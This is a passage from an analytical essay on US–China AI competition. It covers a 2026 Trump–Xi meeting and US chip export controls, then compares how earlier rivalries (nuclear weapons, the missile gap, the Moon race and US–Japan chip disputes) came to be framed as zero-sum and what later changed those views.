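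Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue. Officials may still have discussed AI as part of wider talks, as they did in September. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

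Bessent described the most concrete result in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account mentions Xi's general call for human control but no agreement about military decisions.

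Even if both leaders made the promise, it may not restrict their armed forces much. An officer could take ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI and still be "involved" in the decision. Bessent did not describe any way for either country to check what the other was doing.

Bessent also said the promise had "nothing to do with competition". He thought American companies still had to stay ahead, because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw both a shared interest in preventing an accidental war and a contest over which country had the best technology.

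That same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The leaders' next chance to settle them was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

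### What Trump said that autumn

Trump's own statements varied during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

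In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He particularly objected to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These statements are easier to reconcile if beliefs about the danger of AI are separate from beliefs about the advantage of winning. Between September and November, Trump went from dismissing the danger to accepting that it needed managing, but he still wanted the United States to stay ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he may have raised his estimate of C, the harm from catastrophe, without changing his estimate of W, the winner's advantage. Some of the change may have been tactical, though, because he was speaking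 to different audiences and had just met Xi when he made the last statement.

### Comparing words with chip policy

US chip controls offer a rough check on whether the government acted in line with its statements. The table pairs each of four statements with a change in the controls at around the same time.

| Statement | Tone | Change in chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Cooperative | Tighter, 15 days before |
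| Biden–Xi statement, 16 November 2024 | Cooperative | Tighter, 16 days after |
| US AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Competitive | Looser, 9 days before |
| Trump–Xi meeting, 19 November 2026 | Mostly cooperative | Tighter, 3 days before |

In all four cases, the tone and the controls went in opposite directions. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four cases and the United States changed its controls often. It could also be deliberate. A president who makes a friendly gesture to China may want to show critics at home that he is still tough, and one who promises to win the race has more freedom to sell chips.

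The cooperative statements may have been sincere, because a government can want to prevent accidents with its rival's AI and also want that rival to have fewer chips. But anyone who predicted chip policy from these speeches would have been wrong each time.

### Did the controls push China into self-reliance and a race?

The chip controls are a good test of whether believing in a race can bring one about. They began on a known date, American officials justified them partly by China's ambition to lead in AI, and researchers can observe at least part of both Chinese policy and Chinese companies' purchases.

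The strongest evidence that the controls had an effect comes from Chinese companies. The government had long wanted China to make its own chips, but technology companies mostly preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with familiar software. Once they could no longer rely on that supply, they had a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers gained customers whose orders helped pay for better products. In August 2023, less than a year after the controls began, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC.

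Government spending also increased. China's national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, has raised money in three rounds:

| Year | Billion yuan | Increase on the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | – |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

If the third round had grown by only 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The actual figure was about 15% higher, a modest difference to attribute to the 2022 controls. Two earlier rounds are also too few to establish a trend, and the second came after the United States had restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The fund is only one part of China's support for its chip industry.

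Earlier Chinese plans suggest that the controls did not create China's wish for self-reliance. In 2006 the State Council set a goal of reducing China's dependence on foreign technology to below 30% by 2020 and made advanced chips one of its major projects. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015, aimed for 70% of core components and materials to be domestic by 2025. The 2017 AI plan set the 2030 goal five years before the controls. China has also built dominant solar panel and battery industries, although the United States did not try to cut off China's supplies in the same way.

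But China was already under American restrictions when it wrote those plans. Western countries had limited technology exports to China since the Cold War, and in 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2018, an American ban on sales to ZTE almost put the company out of business. Chinese leaders therefore had reason to fear being cut off long before the controls of October 2022, which may have confirmed a fear that earlier restrictions had created.

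In the summer of 2025, weeks after the United States loosened its controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. The more powerful H200 had a similar reception. In November 2026, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

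If China had wanted self-reliance only because it couldn't buy American chips, it should have bought them when it could, but it ordered few. It may have wanted to make its own chips anyway, which would count against the idea that the contest is self-fulfilling. Or Chinese leaders may have learned from the controls that Washington could stop sales at any time, and still feared this after a later licence allowed sales. The new restrictions of November 2026 would have strengthened that fear. This second explanation supports the idea of a self-fulfilling contest, but the low orders fit both explanations and so don't show which is right.

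Self-reliance is also different from racing to build AGI first. A country could want its own chips just to protect its factories and phone companies. In August 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set goals for spreading AI through the economy, including a usage rate above 90% for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. These goals seem closer to Ding's account of how countries gain from new technology than to a sprint to superintelligence, although a government planning a sprint might not announce it.

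The controls may have increased China's desire to compete, but they may also have slowed the Chinese companies that want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had made for China after the 2022 controls. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, but it is hard to know how efficient the company would have been with better ones.

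By 2022, China's State Council had publicly declared its aim of leading in AI, so American officials were not simply mistaken about China. The US controls therefore do not fit well with Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which starts from a false belief. They more likely strengthened an existing Chinese policy, made it more urgent and gave companies a reason to go along with it. There is much less evidence that they made China race to AGI.

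Nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls, and the records that would explain its leaders' decisions are secret. American policy could test China's motives better than it has so far. If Washington guaranteed a supply of chips for ten years, with a large penalty for breaking the promise, Chinese companies would have less reason to fear being cut off. If they still bought few chips, that would suggest China wanted self-reliance for its own sake. The test would be risky, though, because advocates of the controls think those chips could give China the computing power it lacks.

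## How earlier technology rivalries were framed, and what changed the framing

Governments have opened many of their files on past rivalries. In the files on nuclear weapons, space and US–Japanese high technology, officials describe a contest that only one side could win, and later describe it differently. The files also record what some of those officials said in private, evidence that is missing for AI.

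### Offering to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The idea came from scientists such as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who warned President Roosevelt in 1944 that an arms race would follow the war (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). By March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had a detailed plan. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

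President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. The original version relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order and required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months.

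Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress that without an enforceable ban on atomic weapons, the United States and its dependable allies must have "exclusive supremacy in the field". He usually said the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because the United States and its allies were buying up the world's high-grade uranium. He kept the purchases secret, so few people could question his forecast. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

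Groves's forecast of a long American lead made an agreement look unnecessary. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades, so they preferred no deal to further concessions.

Some American officials changed their minds about cooperating with the Soviet Union on the atomic bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began as a hawk but accepted a cooperative plan in late 1945, after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets. In effect, he had lowered his estimate of the winner's advantage. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize before the Americans shared anything. By September 1945 he was more worried about the bomb itself and dropped that condition. Others moved in the opposite direction as Soviet foreign policy became more aggressive and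 a spy scandal broke. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, asked the American delegate in 1947 to withdraw from the talks.

Soviet records suggest that a gentler plan would also have failed. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that the two men edited Soviet proposals closely and added a call for international inspection after the Americans pointed out that the proposals lacked one. The Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood" that Truman would not give up his.

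The American and Soviet governments both discussed international control of atomic energy while building weapons. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then used its veto in the Security Council to block the plan. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb even if the Americans had trusted it, so American suspicion didn't cause the race.

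The four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons are the closest history comes to a test of a decisive lead. They show that a country can have a weapon nobody else has and still be unable or unwilling to dominate its rivals with it. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, many officials thought diplomacy and alliances could contain the Soviets, and the military was confident enough in its lead to see no hurry. The small size of the American stockpile must have mattered too.

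### A gap that didn't exist

The race for the first atomic bomb began with a mistake. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get there first. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article doesn't blame the scientists, who had little intelligence to go on, but notes that American work later helped the Soviets, who stole its secrets.

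Fifteen years later, Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which the agency later declassified, shows how far its estimates of Soviet ICBMs fell.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Date the force was expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, as a possibility | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
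| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers, as a probability | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Already in service |

Even the last estimate was too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four, at a time when the United States had about 40.

American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some. Because the analysts couldn't watch most of the country, they reasoned that there could be missile sites they had no evidence of. They also assumed the Soviets would build as many ICBMs as they could, since the missiles seemed so valuable to them. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made better estimates of the ICBM force, so the Americans' assumptions were probably as much to blame for the errors as their lack of evidence.

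The error benefited people on both sides. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann notes that the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates, while the Army often gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Day rejects the common story that he was not told about the doubts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was Americans' belief in Soviet power. His bluff brought the Soviet Union short-term prestige and gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

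Better information ended the belief in a missile gap. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually gave the agency an accurate picture. In January 1961, President Eisenhower said the gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). By September, the intelligence agencies had formally lowered their figures.

The United States kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). McNamara argued that the build-up was justified because the Soviets had the capacity in 1961 to build a large force, though there was no evidence that they meant to. He also conceded that the American decision to build up must have affected Soviet plans.

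The Soviet missile force grew afterwards. American analysts put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. McNamara, in a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, expected 600 to 700 by fiscal year 1968. A false belief in a Soviet build-up had come before a real one, as in the pattern Merton described. But the belief can't be the whole cause, because the United States had corrected it before deploying most of its new missiles. The Soviet Union also had another reason to build after it had to back down over Cuba.

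### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days it came close to war with the Soviet Union. Late that year Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to *JFK's AU Speech* (American University, 2013).

Kennedy had warned of a missile gap as a candidate, but he took a very different line in his public answer at American University on 10 June 1963. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying that both alliances had "a mutually deep interest" in peace and in halting the arms race. He asked Americans to reconsider their own attitudes as well as Soviet ones. He also praised Soviet achievements in science and space and recalled the 20 million Soviet dead of the Second World War, according to the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy’s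 Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963*.

He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Other governments could check this themselves, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris around the world. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a crisis hotline, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that one American newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue". Khrushchev told the American negotiator it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

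Leaders in both capitals therefore changed their rhetoric first, and their conduct followed within weeks. It is harder to say how much the crisis contributed, because the three countries had begun negotiating a test ban in 1958 and had all stopped testing from then until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Public fear of fallout was also growing. The crisis probably made a ban more urgent to leaders who already wanted one.

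The treaty didn't limit the rest of the contest. It allowed underground tests, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Each superpower carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and both kept building missiles. After the crisis, a Soviet diplomat told an American official that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The crisis seems to have led to the treaty, but many historians think the humiliation also spurred the Soviet build-up.

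### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, argued that neither superpower could be secure unless the other was too. This was the central idea of what he called "new thinking", and it contradicts a zero-sum view of security.

Gorbachev's conduct changed almost as quickly as his words. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months, even though the United States kept testing. In December 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Soviet leaders admitted foreign inspectors, which Stalin would not have done. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. A government chiefly worried about relative losses would have resisted most of these steps.

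Many scholars credited Gorbachev's ideas with ending the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressure mattered much more than those scholars thought. Western companies were spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union was largely shut out. Its isolation therefore cost it more each year, just as its economy was stagnating and its army and allies were consuming a large share of its output. On this view, Gorbachev's ideas gained support because the old policy had become unaffordable.

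Robert English, who studied the advisers around Gorbachev, replied in 2002 that decline did not dictate any particular response. The order of events gives him some support. Soviet leaders knew about the economic problems by the early 1980s, but neither Yuri Andropov, who took over in 1982, nor Konstantin Chernenko, who followed in 1984, changed course in foreign policy. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that the pressure was still building and that both men were ill and died in office after little more than a year. Decline is a good explanation of why any Soviet leader would have wanted to spend less on arms, but a weaker one of why Gorbachev accepted inspectors, gave up more missiles than the United States did and, in 1989, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

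### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and a second one carrying a dog a month later. In a joke from the time, reported in American Heritage, Americans ask what they will find on the far side of the Moon, and the answer is "Russians". In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, then leader of the Senate Democrats, framed the rivalry as winner-take-all when he said that control of space meant "control of the world".

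Eisenhower's officials knew more than the public and were calmer. American spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, and the United States wanted to use satellites next but feared that Moscow would call this a violation of its territory. Four days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the country "a good turn" by establishing that any country's satellites could pass over others. Quarles saw a gain for both sides where the public saw a defeat, but he couldn't explain why publicly without revealing the plans for spy satellites.

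Kennedy made the contest official in May 1961, when he set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He wanted the United States to rank ahead of the Soviet Union. In a recorded White House meeting in November 1962, he told the head of NASA that the point was to get there before the Russians and that otherwise "I'm not that interested in space".

Ten months later, on 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition". He had suggested a joint flight to Khrushchev in private in June 1961, and Khrushchev had declined. But by 1963 the two leaders had a test ban to build on, and Congress was complaining about the cost of the Moon programme, so a partner would have been useful. On 12 November, ten days before he was killed, Kennedy ordered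 NASA to prepare detailed proposals for cooperation.

The United States and the Soviet Union never carried out Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon landing. Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent, and spending on the American programme kept rising until 1966. Khrushchev's son later said that his father had been ready to accept, but he was recalling conversations from decades earlier, and his is only one account. The records from 1962 and 1963 make it hard to tell what Kennedy wanted. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought an offer was worthwhile whether or not the Soviets accepted.

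The United States and the Soviet Union planned a joint space mission only after the race to the Moon was over. American astronauts landed there in July 1969. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to the mission, which would also test equipment for rescuing each other's crews. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975. Equality mattered in a contest about rank, and the engineers had designed a docking system with two matching halves so that either craft could take the active role. Each did so once.

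Rivalry soon returned. Soviet analysts studied NASA's plans for a reusable space shuttle, concluded that it made no economic sense and inferred that it must have a hidden military purpose. In February 1976, seven months after the handshake in orbit, the Soviet government ordered its own shuttle, which flew once. In 1982 President Reagan let the agreement on space cooperation lapse in protest at martial law in Poland, and a year later he announced a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. The astronauts' mission had resulted from better relations between the two governments, and it couldn't preserve them. Russia became a partner in the American-led space station in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

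### Japan, the ally that became a rival

In the 1980s, Japan was an American ally that hosted American bases. Yet in a 1989 Harris poll for *Business Week*, about two-thirds of Americans said Japan's economy was a more serious threat to their country's future than the Soviet military.

American alarm about Japan had real evidence behind it. In 1986 Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide sales of computer chips, and the next year a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, wrote that relative economic decline and "failing technological leadership" would soon undermine American power. Michael Chinworth records American critics' complaint that Japan used the alliance for economic gain, for instance by turning American military technology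 into commercial products.

The US government acted on this view. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market. A confidential letter recorded the American industry's hope of a 20% share of that market within five years. In 1987 Reagan judged that Japan had not kept its word, and he imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. That year 14 American companies founded SEMATECH, a joint research venture to which the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. Its purpose was to improve American chip manufacturing, whereas the tariffs were meant to hurt Japan.

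If Grieco was right that states worry about relative gains even with allies, that worry should appear here. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared three disputes of the period in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991).

| Technology | What Japan stood to gain | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| FSX fighter aircraft | American aerospace knowledge | Reopened a signed agreement to get better terms |
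| Satellites | A protected home market in which to build an industry | Threatened trade sanctions until Japan opened its government purchasing |
| High-definition television | A lead in the next generation of electronics | Declined to pay for an American competitor |

The FSX was to be a Japanese version of the American F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as a joint project to build at least 130 planes for more than $8.2 billion. Members of Congress feared that the project would teach Japan to compete with Boeing. In 1989 the George H. W. Bush administration renegotiated the deal with Japan to obtain a guaranteed share of the production work for American companies and limits on access to the plane's software.

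Supporters of high-definition television made similar arguments. Rhonda Crane compared the electronics industries to a food chain, with advanced television linked to many others, and warned that the wrong choice could harm national security. But the Bush White House opposed picking industries to subsidize, and the companies' request for more than a billion dollars failed.

Mastanduno found that concern about relative gains shaped policy on the aircraft and the satellites but not on television. The ally was the same in all three cases, and the president was the same for most of the period. The differences came largely from politics inside the United States, including which departments were in charge and what they believed about the role of government. This makes it hard to treat Grieco's k as a fixed property of a pair of countries, because a government can have a high k for one product and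 a low k for another in the same year.

Powell's theory, in which relative gains matter when a lead could become military force, also explains these disputes poorly. It fits the fighter better than the television, but even the fighter's critics were worried about Boeing's sales, not a Japanese attack. Alarm rose in the late 1980s partly because the Soviet threat was receding. As Americans felt less need for an alliance against a common enemy, they found Japan's success harder to accept.

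The alarm about Japan faded because circumstances changed. Japan's stock market crashed in 1990 and its economy stagnated. American companies regained the lead in chip sales in 1993, partly because they dominated microprocessors and South Korean companies took memory chip business from Japan. Japan's lead in television was in an analogue system, and an American company made that system obsolete by proposing a fully digital one in 1990.

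Public opinion followed slowly. In the Chicago Council's surveys, about 60% of Americans called economic competition from Japan a critical threat in both 1990 and 1994, and 45% still did in 1998. *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?* (Latham 1996), a paper from the free-market Cato Institute, was still criticizing Washington for demanding special trade arrangements from Japan. The chip agreement ended in the summer of 1996, and its replacement had no market-share target.

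Little of this looks like people adopting a positive-sum view. Americans may have stopped worrying about Japan because they were ahead again. That fits the experiments Davidai and Tepper reviewed, in which affirming America's advantage over China had a similar effect. People who relax for this reason will probably worry again when a new competitor appears.

### Testing the causes

Four explanations for a change of view recur in these histories. Each fits at least one case well, but each proposed cause was also present at another time without having the same effect.

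| Possible cause | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A shared scare | Test ban after the Cuban crisis, 1963 | Baruch Plan after Hiroshima, 1946 |
| Parity | Arms limits of 1972 | Renewed hostility around 1980 |
| A new leader | Gorbachev, 1985 | Andropov, 1982 |
| A rival's weakness | Japan in the 1990s | Soviet missile shortage, 1961 |

A frightening event seems to weaken a zero-sum view of a rivalry only if it frightens the leaders on both sides. Hiroshima frightened many Americans into considering ideas they would once have called naive, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both came close to a war that would have destroyed their countries, and each knew that the other had too.

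Parity made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to write an arms control deal, because equal sides can make equal concessions, but it didn't make them want one. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the few changes that might have saved international control in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Soviet premier Kosygin was bemused when McNamara explained to him in June 1967 why missile defences were destabilizing, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences and froze their numbers of missile launchers. Even so, the National Security Archive describes both as unwilling to be inferior and still seeking an advantage, and they kept fitting more warheads to each missile. Relations had collapsed by 1980,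 although neither side could disarm the other.

New leaders get too much credit for easing rivalries, because people remember the ones who changed policy. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in 1964 and oversaw a huge missile build-up. Kennedy took office in 1961 promising more missiles, then gave his conciliatory speech in 1963. Reagan also changed his approach while in office. In January 1984, two months after a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war, he gave a speech about the interests ordinary Russians and Americans shared. Gorbachev didn't take power until 14 months later.

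Japan's economic slump eased Americans' fears of it as a rival, but the United States continued its military build-up after learning that the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs. The Soviet weakness seemed less likely to last. Japan's slump went on for years, whereas McNamara thought the Soviets could catch up quickly if they chose to. American programmes already under way also had supporters in the Air Force, Congress and industry, who had no reason to want them smaller.

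The successes and failures also differed in how easily each side could check on the other. The 1963 treaty covered the tests that countries could detect from abroad and left out those that required inspectors. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites. The Baruch Plan needed inspections so thorough that Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin probably could only have seen them as a threat to his rule. The exception is the 1987 missile treaty, for which Gorbachev accepted inspectors. The inspections were possible because his view of the rivalry had already changed.

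### How much the cases can show

All of these cases are familiar because something memorable happened in them, and a different selection could give a different impression. In 1969 Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. Taken alone, this case would suggest that rivals respond to restraint by cheating, whereas the test ban would suggest that they reciprocate.

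The cases also aren't independent. The same two governments appear in the nuclear and space rivalries, and the end of their conflict affected how Americans saw Japan, so there are far fewer separate observations than episodes. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the period from 1943 to 1951 as close to a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the result. They look for evidence in how people formed their beliefs rather than in outcomes. They also had far more material on American decisions than on Soviet ones.

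These technologies differ from AI and from one another. Only one country could be first on the Moon, but rival countries could both sell chips and satellites. Governments controlled nuclear research, but private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than an AI model's capabilities. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference, which bears on whether AI rivals could make a deal like the one in 1972. Additional nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate, so each superpower could eventually stop adding launchers without feeling defenceless. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful.
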